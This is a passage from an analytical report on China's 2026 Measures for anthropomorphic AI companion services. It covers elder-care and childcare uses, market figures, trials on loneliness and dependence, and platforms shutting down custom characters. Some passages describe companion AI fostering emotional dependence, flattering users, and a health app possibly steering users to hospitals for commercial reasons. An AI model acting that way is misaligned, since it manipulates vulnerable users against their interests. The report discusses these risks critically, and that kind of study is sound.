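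Industry groups also write voluntary standards. In October 2025, a quality association in Hebei province (河北省质量信息协会) circulated a draft specification for medical and elder-care robots, *医养服务机器人通用技术规范* (2025). The draft carries the international classification code for industrial robots and manipulators, which fits a machine that lifts patients, but one would not expect to find rules on companionship under that code.

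A physical standard is still useful for companion devices, since a robot could trip the older person using it. But a robot could pass every test of its motors and battery and still break the Measures' ban on inducing dependence. Buyers may easily take a certificate of physical safety as reassurance about dependence too.

### How large is the market?

Estimates of the market vary widely because they measure different things. Just Security cites a forecast of more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, which covers AI companions for users of all ages. An estimate in the Chinese trade press put the market for elder-care robots at about 9.1 billion yuan (about US$1.3 billion) in 2025, growing by almost 20% a year. If that growth continued, the elder-care robot market would reach about 13 billion yuan in 2027, roughly a ninth of the forecast for AI companions.

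Neither number is an estimate of companionship for older people, because the first includes virtual girlfriends for students and the second includes machines that help people bathe. Both also circulate without an explanation of how they were calculated, so readers can't check what counts as a companion or a robot, or whether the figures measure sales, investment or something else. The trade press also reports growth of 120% a year for companion robots, but the increase could still be small if the starting figure was very low.

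According to an exhibitor cited in China Daily's *AI opens new pathways in eldercare* (2026), visitors to a large elder-care fair in Shanghai in June 2026 were looking first for AI-powered wheelchairs and exoskeletons to help with stairs and getting about. This is weak evidence of what families want to buy, because it comes from one trade fair, and people with mobility problems are more likely to attend one than people who are merely lonely. Still, it fits the spending programmes better than it fits the excitement about AI companions.

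### Museum guides and dead poets

Article 6 included cultural dissemination from the start, and China already has many examples. The National Museum of China introduced a virtual employee called Ai Wenwen in 2022. The Dunhuang Academy, which looks after the Buddhist cave paintings at Mogao, presented its own virtual character that year. The publisher Zhonghua Book Company has created a digital version of Su Dongpo, an eleventh-century poet.

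Most AI museum guides would fall outside the Measures because they have no continuing emotional interaction with visitors. A screen showing the Tang-dynasty poet Li Bai explaining a wine cup is close to the question-and-answer tools that Article 2 excludes. If the museum offers Li Bai as a phone app that remembers a user's troubles and sends her a consoling poem every evening, the Measures probably apply. Article 6 encourages cultural uses in general, but it therefore matters mainly for the unusual ones that also involve continuing emotional interaction.

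Such a service would have to be careful about history because Article 8 forbids content that promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts that challenge the Communist Party's version of the past. An AI version of the poet Li Bai could probably talk about wine and the moon without much danger, but an AI revolutionary hero that answers freely and sometimes makes things up would be much riskier.

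The CAC's draft rules on virtual humans, open for comment until 6 May 2026, would cover digital figures with a human appearance, voice or manner, including many cultural characters, whether or not they are companions. The draft divides responsibility among technology suppliers, service providers, the organisations or people that use the service, and the platforms that distribute it. 段 and colleagues stress that users of the service would share the provider's duties to disclose that the figure is virtual, check its content and respond to emergencies.

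If a county museum rents a virtual guide from a technology company, the museum could count as a user of the service in this sense under the draft, and would then have to do some of the checking itself. That might be a considerable burden for a museum with six employees, but its staff are the ones who know whether the guide's dates are right.

If the company models the guide on a living actress, it needs her separate consent to use sensitive personal information such as her face. If she later withdrew that consent, the provider would have to delete the virtual human. The draft also protects pen names, stage names and online names that the public recognises, so imitating a famous blogger could cause legal trouble even without using the blogger's legal name.

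The draft's rules on imitating the dead matter more for recent figures than for ancient ones. Li Bai died in 762 and has no close relatives who could object, while a novelist who died in 2019 may well have a widow and children with firm opinions about what his digital double should say. The rules could slow cultural projects about modern writers but also make them much less likely to end in court.

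### Childcare without virtual relatives

The regulators added childcare to the encouraged uses in the same text that bans virtual relatives, virtual partners and other virtual intimate relationships for minors (China Daily, *Policy Digest*, 2026). The encouragement and the ban are compatible, but together they allow only a fairly limited range of childcare uses.

For example, a mother working in Shenzhen might want a toy bear that tells bedtime stories in her voice to her six-year-old son, who lives with his grandparents in Hunan. If the bear only plays recordings of her reading, the Measures do not apply because there is no interaction. If it answers his questions as though it were his mother, it is a virtual relative, and the company may not offer it to him. Her consent makes no difference, even though the bear imitates her and she asked for it.

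So Mr Chen may talk to an imitation of his dead wife, but the boy may not talk to one of his mother, who is alive. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a six-year-old may not understand that the bear is not really his mother, and the company could profit from his confusion. The boy can also talk to his real mother by video call.

With a parent's consent, the company could still give the bear its own character. It might tell stories, practise counting and remind the boy to brush his teeth. It is less clear how affectionate the bear may be. Greeting him as a friend is probably acceptable, but telling him every night that it loves him more than anybody else might well count as another "virtual intimate relationship". The Measures do not define that term, and companies are most likely to succeed with children if children love their characters.

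Many useful products for children avoid the problem. A program that only teaches reading is outside the Measures, and an assistant that advises parents about fevers has adult users. That leaves Article 6 to encourage services that a child returns to for emotional contact but that never become intimate, and it's not obvious how many such services there are.

It also receives little state support. The robot pilots, research grants and local schemes described above are all for older people or for robots in general. The November 2026 plan also covers services for young children, but the products it encourages are those suited to elder care.

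### Who are the "specific groups"?

The Measures do not specify which people the fourth encouraged use is for. It is most likely for disabled people, because AI Plus groups disability support with elder care and childcare. Haidian's draft plan also combines disability support with elder care. It would invite disabled people to test new products and set aside part of a planned elder-care technology park for companies that serve them.

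A companion could be useful to people in specific groups. An autistic adult might use one to rehearse a job interview, and a blind man might want one that describes his post and then chats with him. But the wording is loose enough to include people who are recently bereaved, depressed or isolated, so a company could describe almost any lonely customer as a member of a specific group.

This use also has the weakest protection of the four, because the rules leave a gap, which 董 and 汪 want to close, for adults with an intellectual disability or a serious mental illness. A provider that builds a companion especially for these adults must report in its security assessment how it protects "minors, older people and other groups", but no article specifies what that protection should be.

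## What do older people use, and does AI companionship help them?

Older people in China who turn to AI for company seem to use ordinary chatbots more than companion apps. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used AI in the previous three months for company, to share everyday experiences, to express feelings or to seek reassurance. Among those 168, who could name more than one app, 84% named Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant, 34% named DeepSeek and 15% named Kimi. These products are the hardest to classify under Article 2 of the Measures.

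### Chatbots, speakers and robots

A phone chatbot suits people who find typing difficult, because they can hold down a button and speak. Many Chinese colleges for older people now teach them to chat, make videos and write with AI, according to KrASIA's *Auntie AI*. The technology company Tencent has collected more than 9,000 real questions and answers from older people to train its model to understand them better.

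Smart speakers take even less skill to use. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has talked to her speaker every day for two years. Her daughter gave her the speaker, then taught her to use an AI assistant on her phone and stuck written instructions to the back of the phone case. The teacher likes that the AI doesn't lose patience when her poor memory makes her repeat a question. One satisfied user is weak evidence that AI companionship helps, but the daughter's role is probably typical. In Guangzhou, about a quarter of the people who used AI for company had help operating it.

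Robots are more common in institutions and in publicly supported schemes. A March 2025 photograph in Caixin's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) shows an older resident of a Hangzhou welfare centre chatting with Xiaoxi, a care robot that runs on a large AI model. Three months later, a Shanghai company launched Xiao Bai. *Current application and future pathways of smart older adult care services* calls it China's first AI companion robot, but that may not be accurate because Xiaoxi was already in use. Robotic pets are simpler. They respond to touch and sound, and some do not talk.

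### How a desktop care robot works

Zhang Weirong, who is 76, orders food by speaking to one of the desktop care robots on Yuexiu Road in Tianjin, as China Daily reports. A device of this general type works roughly as follows:

1. A microphone records the user's voice, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. A strong dialect or a loud television can cause mistakes at this point, and every later step depends on the text.
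2. The software sends the text to a language model, usually on a remote server, along with instructions about the character the device should play and some stored notes about the user.
3. The model works out what the user wants. It turns a request like Zhang's into an order. If the user only wants to talk, it writes a reply.
4. Another program reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice.
5. The software saves details that may be useful later, such as a grandson's name or a bad knee.
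6. If the device has an alarm function, a separate program watches for a fall, a pressed button or certain words, and alerts relatives or care staff.

The fifth step makes a chatbot feel like a companion. A language model does not normally remember yesterday's conversation by itself, so the software has to store notes and give them to the model again the next day. Errors can persist in the same way. If a user's husband has died and nobody corrects a note that lists him as alive, the device may ask after him every morning.

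A plain button can call a nurse just as well as an AI companion can, so evidence that a companion's alarm saved someone's life does not show that chatting with it helped.

### How many older people use AI for company?

The large published figures cover users of all ages. Mobile AI apps had 722 million monthly users in China at the end of 2025, according to the data company QuestMobile. Qwen, Alibaba's assistant and the second most popular after Doubao, had about 166 million in March 2026, according to Just Security. Neither figure measures how many users are over 60 or how many want company.

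Ant Group says more than 25% of users of Afu, its health app, are over 55. That figure concerns health advice and includes many people who are not yet old under Chinese law. Alibaba and a college for seniors surveyed about 5,500 older people and found that the oldest were less likely to start using AI, but those who did tended to use it more often and stick with it longer. People with links to a college are probably more active than average.

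The Guangzhou survey covered the right question, but its 39% figure is not an estimate for the city or for China, because the researchers recruited through six community health centres chosen partly for their willingness to help. Among the people who used AI for company, 36% did so less than once a week and 26% on at least five days a week.

Surveys of demand deserve much less trust, because people can say they would consider a robot without having to buy or use one. *Current application and future pathways of smart older adult care services* repeats a Tencent finding that 98% of respondents would consider AI companionship for unmet social needs, and an estimate that potential demand for companion robots among older people is about 420 billion yuan (about US$62 billion). That demand figure is around 46 times the trade-press estimate of the entire Chinese market for elder-care robots in 2025.

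### Does it reduce loneliness?

In Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, although they had fewer relatives and friends to rely on. Chen and colleagues measured loneliness with three standard questions, scored from 3 to 9 in total. Users averaged 5.0 and non-users 5.9. After adjusting for age, income, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances, they estimated a gap of about 1.2 points for people with average social networks. The gap was 1.6 points for those with relatively few contacts and 0.7 for those with many.

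This is a large difference, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and it fits the hope that AI most helps people who have the least company. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they had no measure of how lonely people were before they started using AI. Users may have been less lonely to begin with, because sociable, cheerful people may be readier to try a talking app and very lonely people may have nobody to install it for them. Adjusting for education and confidence with phones removes only some of this problem.

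Chinese trials could settle whether AI companionship itself helps older people, but the results of the important one have not yet been published. Huang, Qie and Sun (2025), in *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, registered a randomised trial with about 400 older people in rural Jiangsu. A computer assigned whole villages either to an AI companion or to life as usual. The treatment group would receive training and be encouraged to talk with the companion at least once a day for six months, until 30 June 2026. The researchers planned to measure loneliness, life satisfaction and happiness.

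Assigning whole villages makes sense because neighbours talk, and a woman in the control group might otherwise borrow the companion next door. It also lets the researchers see whether the companion affects people who don't have one. The registration doesn't give the number of villages, which matters as much as the number of people. Four hundred people in forty villages would give a much more reliable result than four hundred in six, because one village may have a good harvest or a bad winter, and this would distort the result less if there were more villages.

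Other Chinese studies are much smaller or have a different purpose. The review *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* describes a study that compared ChatGPT with mindfulness exercises for people over 60. Four people completed the ChatGPT programme and eight completed the exercises, and some found the chatbot robotic. Jiao, Li and Liu (2026), in *Addressing loneliness by AI chatbot*, studied older people whose children had left home and found that they valued the chatbot's company and responsiveness. Qualitative research like this can explain why people like a chatbot, but it cannot measure how much the chatbot reduces their loneliness.

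The best recent trial in East Asia is Murayama and Takase (2025), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. It randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo to either four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo or no service. It did not test AI conversation. Among the 68 who finished, whose average age was 82, the robot group improved by 3.1 points more than the control group on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80.

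Human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies, which it read aloud along with automatic reminders, quizzes and messages from relatives. Murayama and Takase think the results probably apply to automated robots too, because users of those report similar experiences. That conclusion seems too strong, since their own participants said that human-written speech made the conversations feel authentic, and a lonely person who hears from a thoughtful stranger five times a day is getting some human company.

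The benefit was also less than half the 7-point difference that the researchers had treated as meaningful when they planned the trial. Participants knew which group they were in. Staff from SECOM, one of the two companies that ran the service, set up the robots and handed out the questionnaires, which may have encouraged polite answers.

### What happens when researchers combine the trials?

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants. None took place in mainland China. Six of the eight date from before 2025, so they belong to the history of care robots and computer training more than to the study of today's chatbots:

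| Place and year | People | Average age | Length | What they used | Loneliness measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2015 | 142 | About 74 | 12 weeks | Computer program for mental exercises | No |
| New Zealand, 2017 | 24 | About 84 | 6 weeks | Companion robot | No |
| Australia, 2020 | 43 | About 86 | 6 weeks | Companion robot | No |
| South Korea, 2021 | 135 | About 76 | 6 weeks | Mental exercises with a humanoid robot | No |
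| United Kingdom, 2022 | 33 | About 82 | 2 weeks | Social robot | Yes |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 118 | About 82 | 6 weeks | Companion robot, in groups | Yes |
| South Korea, 2025 | 66 | About 84 | 6 weeks | Social robot programme | No |
| United States, 2025 | 50 | About 79 | 12 weeks | Voice assistant | Yes |

Only three trials, with 201 people in total, measured loneliness. The pooled estimate was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, which is compatible with a very large benefit or serious harm. Gou and colleagues correctly report no significant effect, but this isn't evidence that companions fail to reduce loneliness, because the trials were too small and too different from one another to answer the question.

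An earlier review, *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, from February 2025, seems much more encouraging. Six of its nine studies found a significant reduction in loneliness, mostly with social robots. But some studies had no control group and only compared people before and after the intervention. Counting how many studies found a reduction also ignores how large each study was and how large its effect was, so the two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

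The American trial is the only one of the eight that tested a talking assistant of a kind many people could have at home. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* appears to describe the same trial in more detail. All 50 participants lived alone with chronic pain. Both groups talked to a voice assistant twice a day, so the trial compares two ways of using it. Loneliness fell significantly in the group with the richer routine. An average that treats one group as an ordinary control may understate the assistant's effect.

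The same review reports on 291 older people who lived alone and had an AI smart speaker. Frequent users were less lonely after two months. There was no random assignment, so people may have used the speaker more because they were already feeling better.

A pilot programme in New York gave nearly 1,000 older adults an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness, according to Fortune (2026). The programme had many more participants than any of the trials, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to the chatbot. People tend to join such programmes when they feel particularly lonely, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway.

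Longer-term research on adults of all ages is less favourable. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to PsyPost, its findings suggest that lonely people who turn to chatbots for company may become lonelier over time. Talking to a chatbot could comfort someone for an evening and still leave them lonelier after a year. But an 85-year-old who can no longer manage the stairs may lose less by staying in with a chatbot than a 30-year-old who could be out meeting people.

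### Depression, memory and thinking

The trials give somewhat firmer evidence on depression. Gou and colleagues combined seven of them and found that depression fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.02. This is a small effect, and the interval almost reaches zero. Programmes built around mental exercises gave more consistent results than those built around companionship, so the finding supports mental exercises more than it supports AI companions.

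In Tokyo, depression scores on a 24-point scale fell by 1.3 points more in the robot group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A separate measure of general well-being improved by 1.9 points out of 25. Among the 291 smart-speaker users, depression fell in both frequent and occasional users, so the speaker may not have been responsible.

For people with dementia, the older evidence on robots is mixed. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises an analysis of 14 studies from 2011 to 2019, with 1,256 participants. The devices included Paro, a robotic seal, and lifelike baby dolls. They had no measurable effect on thinking and memory or on depression, but people became less agitated and interacted somewhat more with others. A robotic seal is very different from a chatbot that can talk with people about their lives, so neither the good results nor the bad ones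 carry over directly to chatbots.

*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* reports on a trial of Kabochan, a talking doll-like robot, with 103 nursing-home residents. Caregivers' distress over residents' symptoms had fallen by week 16, but the symptoms returned after the researchers withdrew the robot. This pattern is good evidence that the robot had an effect. It also suggests that a home should consider how a pilot will end before starting it.

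Studies of modern language models in dementia are still very small. In one, eight people with early dementia tried a companion based on GPT-4 for about a month, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*. They enjoyed the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversations, and stressed that nothing replaces human contact. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed older Japanese people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis for 18 months, but included only five of them.

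### Do people see less of each other?

A person can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people, so contact needs to be measured separately from loneliness. In the Tokyo trial, the robot group had 36.6 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives beforehand and 36.8 afterwards, and the control group hardly changed either. The robot did not visibly displace human contact in four weeks, but the confidence interval includes a loss or gain of more than seven contacts a month, which would be a considerable change for someone living alone.

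BOCCO emo's design may also have protected users' contact with other people, because relatives could send messages through it. One 89-year-old woman was happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren that way. A chatbot with no link to the family might have a different effect.

Studies of general users point to a risk that AI companionship displaces human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained use for companionship to less human interaction and, through that, to lower well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the users did not take the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

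An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT is more relevant to people who use Doubao. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study conducted with OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with AI rose by 11.6%. Discussing non-personal topics made almost no difference.

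Shi and colleagues conclude that people drift into emotional reliance on AI through everyday use, and that rules for companion apps alone will miss most of it. Their argument is persuasive about which products the rules should cover. However, the change they measured was in what people said they would prefer, which may not match what they do. For example, a widow might prefer to tell Doubao about her sleepless nights because her friends have heard it all before, but still play mahjong with them every week. The participants were also not a sample of older people.

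### The "Finnish study" of nearly 2,000 users

Beijing Review cites a two-year Finnish study, reported in April 2026, as evidence that AI companions can ease loneliness but that long-term use is linked to anxiety, depression and other negative emotions. The original paper, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was not about older people and did not follow anyone's use of a companion for two years.

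The researchers collected public posts on Reddit, an American discussion site, by people who wrote about "my Replika" (Replika is a companion app). They compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. After matching these people with similar Reddit users, the researchers had 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups: people who posted about general chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who did neither.

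The study measured loneliness with software that classified the language of the posts, not with a questionnaire. The share of posts that sounded lonely rose by about half a percentage point relative to the comparison groups, and language suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The press summary is therefore wrong about the benefit for loneliness. The reports of comfort came from interviews, not from the posts. The results for anxiety were also inconsistent, and by one measure Replika users did better than voice-assistant users.

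The effect looks much larger in relative terms. By one calculation, lonely language was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than in the comparison groups. But in the study's data, it barely changed among Replika users and fell in the other groups. That could still mean that Replika kept people from recovering, which is different from making contented people miserable.

Using the first post in a Replika forum as the starting date is also a problem, because some people had probably been talking to Replika for months during the "before" year. Others may have joined the forum because a relationship had just ended. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out events like this.

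Reddit does not publish its users' ages, so some of the 1,984 users may have been old, but the researchers note that the site's users tend to be younger and more often male. They also interviewed 18 people in the United States, none over 50. Calling the study "Finnish" is also only partly right. The lead researcher came from Aalto University in Finland but did most of the work while visiting the University of Illinois, with colleagues there and in Singapore. A Finnish research institute and a Singaporean university provided funding.

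Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says of companion users in an Aalto University statement that "over time, people stop reaching out." Some of the interviews support this, but the Reddit analysis did not measure offline contact. The finding is a good reason to study whether the same pattern exists among older Chinese users, but not enough to assume that it does.

### Harms to older users

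**Dependence.** In the Guangzhou survey, Chen and colleagues asked the 168 older users whether they relied on AI to calm down, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, found it hard to stop, and struggled to manage their emotions without it. Their dependence averaged 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Users who scored one point higher on dependence tended to score 0.75 points higher on loneliness, even when they used AI equally often.

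Compared with the gap between users and non-users, this means roughly that a user with a dependence score of about 4.3 would be as lonely as a similar person who did not use AI for company. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate analyses. Some of the link between dependence and loneliness is probably also due to the questions themselves, since people who are rarely upset have little reason to say that they rely on AI when they are. Loneliness may also lead to dependence as easily as the reverse.

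There is evidence that some older users are dependent and lonely, but not that AI caused this. The wider literature has the same gap. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, describes dependence and the replacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users, but finds that nobody has yet measured these effects across a population.

**Health advice.** The retired teacher in Changchun asks her AI whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes, and whether her blood-pressure medicine is safe to take with cold medicine. The magazine praises the answers as thoughtful and well organised, but that doesn't show they are correct. Some cold medicines contain decongestants that raise blood pressure, so a confident mistake could hurt her. This is a risk, not a documented injury, and a good answer at 11 at night might also stop her from taking the wrong pill.

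A correct answer can also serve the company's interests. Ant Group's Afu suggests doctors and hospitals when a user seems to need care, and KrASIA reports concern over whether it does so in the user's best interest. There is a precedent in Baidu's search engine, which used to give the top places to the hospitals that paid most for advertising. A friendly voice recommending one hospital is harder for an older person to question than a list of search results, which at least shows several.

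**Fraud and false celebrities.** Two well-known Chinese cases involved short videos rather than AI companions. In 2020 the media reported that a woman in her sixties in Jiangxi province believed the actor Jin Dong was in love with her, because accounts on a video app had dubbed declarations of love over clips of him. In December 2024 the Shanghai doctor Zhang Wenhong complained that AI-made videos were using his face and voice to sell protein bars.

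Crude editing was enough to create the Jiangxi woman's attachment, without generative AI or a character that could reply to her. A fake celebrity who remembered her birthday would presumably be much more convincing, but this is an inference about what criminals could do with an AI companion, not something the cases show.

**Privacy.** A companion that remembers has to store what people tell it, and one that raises alarms has to keep listening or watching. In the Tokyo trial, participants told a small robot their daily worries, and a changing team of operators read them. Participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers did not analyse the conversations, to protect personal information. Older people whose families buy them a similar device may never learn who reads their messages.

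### From a few hundred people to millions

Public programmes already buy or support such devices, so officials need to know what would happen if they gave them to very many people. A randomised trial can show whether a particular companion helped a particular group over a particular period. The Jiangsu trial should do this for rural people over six months, which is more useful for China than all eight trials that Gou and colleagues pooled.

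It will still compare an AI companion with nothing, though a county with a fixed budget could instead pay for a lunch club or weekly calls from volunteers. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in Canada that compared a chatbot with human contact. Each of the 296 new students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

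Students in their first term are surrounded by people who want new friends, so they had unusually good alternatives to the chatbot. In a village that most younger people have left, the realistic alternative may be television. A Chinese trial therefore needs a group that gets human contact instead of the companion. If a weekly call worked as well as the companion, the county could choose whichever was cheaper or better liked.

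Volunteers for trials also differ from the people a national programme would reach. The Tokyo researchers excluded anyone with cognitive or physical impairments, and 94% of those they analysed were women. The Jiangsu participants receive training. A half-deaf man with early dementia who gets a robot by post may never unpack it, or may use it in ways that nobody tested.

A trial with a treatment group of 200, as planned in Jiangsu, is too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a companion contributed to a serious crisis in one in every thousand users over six months. A group of 200 would have about an 82% chance of containing no such case. If 1% of China's older population used the same companion, there would be more than 3,200 cases. A large programme would therefore need a system for reporting incidents and someone independent to read the reports.

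The product will also change, because companies replace language models every few months, and a new version may be more flattering or more careful than the one in the trial. Researchers could account for this by measuring loneliness and contact repeatedly during a roll-out rather than relying on one early result. Tsinghua University and Runze are leading a planned three-year study of up to 500 households. It would be long enough to detect such changes, but without a comparison group, researchers couldn't separate them from the effects of growing older.

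Local governments could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. Most cannot supply every interested resident at once, so they could choose the first recipients by lottery, offer some of the others a weekly call from a volunteer, and follow everyone for a year. On Yuexiu Road in Tianjin alone, desktop robots already reach more than ten times as many older people as took part in the eight pooled trials combined.

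## What happened after the rules took effect in July 2026?

The biggest changes came in the two weeks before the Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance removed custom characters from their general AI apps and kept the ordinary assistants. A custom character was a chatbot with its own name, personality and often voice, designed by a user or the company.

English-language reports often call these characters "agents", the usual translation of 智能体. As Maynard points out in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, this term makes it sound as if the companies were retreating from AI that carries out tasks. The change was narrower, but the companies did close the whole function, so some users probably lost study aids they had made as well as companions.

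### Twelve days' notice

Tencent acted first, telling users of its Yuanbao app in June that it would remove the characters on 30 June. On the evening of 3 July, ByteDance announced the end of Doubao's characters, and Alibaba's notice for Qwen was public by the next day. ByteDance and Alibaba both chose 15 July as the closing date.

What users could keep depended on the app. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, compared the arrangements:

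| App | Characters ended | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 30 June | Text, screenshots or shareable images that they saved before the closure |
| Qwen | 15 July | Text, screenshots or exported conversations that they saved before the closure |
| Doubao | 15 July | The same kinds of copies, with records still readable until 15 October |

ByteDance therefore gave 12 days' notice, slightly more than the ten Just Security reports. Alibaba's notice period is less certain. One reported notice gave 10 July as the end date for user-made characters and human-like interaction, and another gave 15 July for the whole function. If the earlier date applied, some Qwen users had about a week's notice.

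During Doubao's three extra months, users could only read and save old conversations. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes 15 October as the date of permanent deletion. According to the notice, users could no longer view or recover the records in the app after that date, and ByteDance would process the data under its privacy policy. This wording doesn't make clear whether the company would keep the conversations, which users might reasonably want to know.

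NetEase Cloud Music completely shut down a smaller service, its companion app Miaoshi, on 14 July after about a month's notice, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能* (2026). Its customer service called the closure a normal business adjustment.

Nobody has published the number of people who lost an AI character. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, but that includes people who used the app only for other tasks, such as translation or homework. The last public count of Doubao's characters, from May 2024, was more than 8 million. Some people had made several, and the app had only 26 million monthly users at the time.

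### Maoxiang and the apps that stayed open

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app, where they could still create characters. Sixth Tone describes the three months as a period for moving characters there. But the two apps' servers are not connected, and ByteDance's notice did not guarantee that old characters or their histories would transfer. Users had to rebuild a companion from its description and whatever conversations they had saved.

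Maoxiang reportedly reminds users of the time after two hours and limits what minors can do. In its minor mode, only four characters remain: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. But Just Security found that, under the privacy policy Maoxiang updated on 15 July, the company "may" verify a user's age, and that the mode starts when users say they are under age or when they or a guardian turn it on. These measures seem weak, given that Article 14 requires effective steps to identify minors. Even a strict identity check can miss a child who registers with an adult's number.

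Other companion apps also kept operating. Xingye's mode for minors asks for a guardian's details, offers fewer characters and closes overnight. Zhumengdao, the app in the 2025 case of the ten-year-old girl, began requiring identity checks for adults. On 13 July its operator also promised stricter content review and clearer AI labels.

Some of these changes followed press reports. In April and May, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps and found that they could skip the youth mode with one tap and that characters made sexual suggestions. On 28 May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district said it had made one of the apps, EchoMe, withdraw from sale to fix its problems. EchoMe had still not returned by 21 July, according to the newspaper's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). Another app, MoMood, suspended its service on 21 May. When the reporters tried it again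 on 14 July, users under 18 could choose only English practice or a character offering emotional guidance.

Not every app complied by the 15 July deadline. The reporters returned several times after that date to an app called Miaowu Xiaoshouji and found that it had added identity checks but still offered vulgar characters. Some characters were listed as 16 years old.

### What the law required and what the companies chose

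The Measures do not ban custom characters for adults, and Article 14 bans virtual relatives and partners only for minors. Some companies closed the custom-character function to everybody, which the Measures did not require and which Maoxiang and Xingye did not do.

ByteDance gave "product function adjustment" as its reason and did not cite the Measures. But three competitors removed the same feature within 16 days, two of them on the day the rules took effect, so the Measures very likely played a part.

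Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, offers a plausible explanation in Southern Metropolis Daily. A character that starts as a tool can become a companion, and so come under the Measures, if it remembers the user's feelings. Zhang says the platforms had far too many characters to check one by one, so they shut off access to be safe.

Tian Feng, who heads a think tank, puts more weight on cost. Article 22 requires a platform to file a security assessment once it passes a certain number of users, and Tian argues that reviewing user-made characters would be unlimited work for a large platform. Moving them out of the main app would then be the cheapest way to comply, especially for companies that now want to sell tools for work.

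Article 22 doesn't quite support that argument, because passing the threshold triggers an assessment, not liability for each character. ByteDance also still has to deal with user-made characters on Maoxiang. But Tian is probably right that ByteDance benefits from keeping its companion app separate from its assistant. The company would lose much less if regulators suspended a companion app than if they suspended an assistant with 382 million users.

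The companies had even more freedom over how to close. Article 20 requires advance notice but sets no minimum period, so 12 days' notice appears to be lawful. Article 16 gives users the right to copy their conversations, but Tencent closed its characters on 30 June, before that right existed under the Measures. Neither article requires companies to export characters in a form that other apps can use.

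Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety throughout a service's life, including its termination. A reasonable reading is that providers must help dependent users through a closure. Someone who feels unable to stop using a companion is likely to need more help when it shuts down than they got from a pop-up while it was running.

### What users lost

Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, had talked to a video game character on Doubao for two years, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that it had pulled her out of self-doubt and that the closure felt like a breakup.

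Another user, surnamed Chen, built a character from recordings of her former boyfriend's voice. She and the character exchanged over 35,000 messages in about eight months, roughly 150 a day. She says talking to it became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When the character was removed, she joined a group defending users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her former boyfriend on a third platform. The Measures aim to prevent this kind of dependence, but hers continued after she lost the character.

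Yuan and colleagues studied reactions like these on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social platform. Three of the researchers, Yunhao Yuan, Renwen Zhang and Talayeh Aledavood, had also worked on the Reddit study of Replika users.

The researchers searched for posts from 10 April to 10 August 2026 that combined terms about the shutdown with terms about AI companionship. After excluding videos, they had 4,035 posts. A language model running on their own computers selected 1,556 of these as relevant. In a test on 200 posts, the model matched the researchers' judgment 94.5% of the time.

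The researchers then drew 120 posts at random from before, during and after the shutdown, making sure the sample included short and long posts and busy and quiet discussions. By the time they collected the comments, 31 posts had disappeared. That left 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, which they read and coded themselves.

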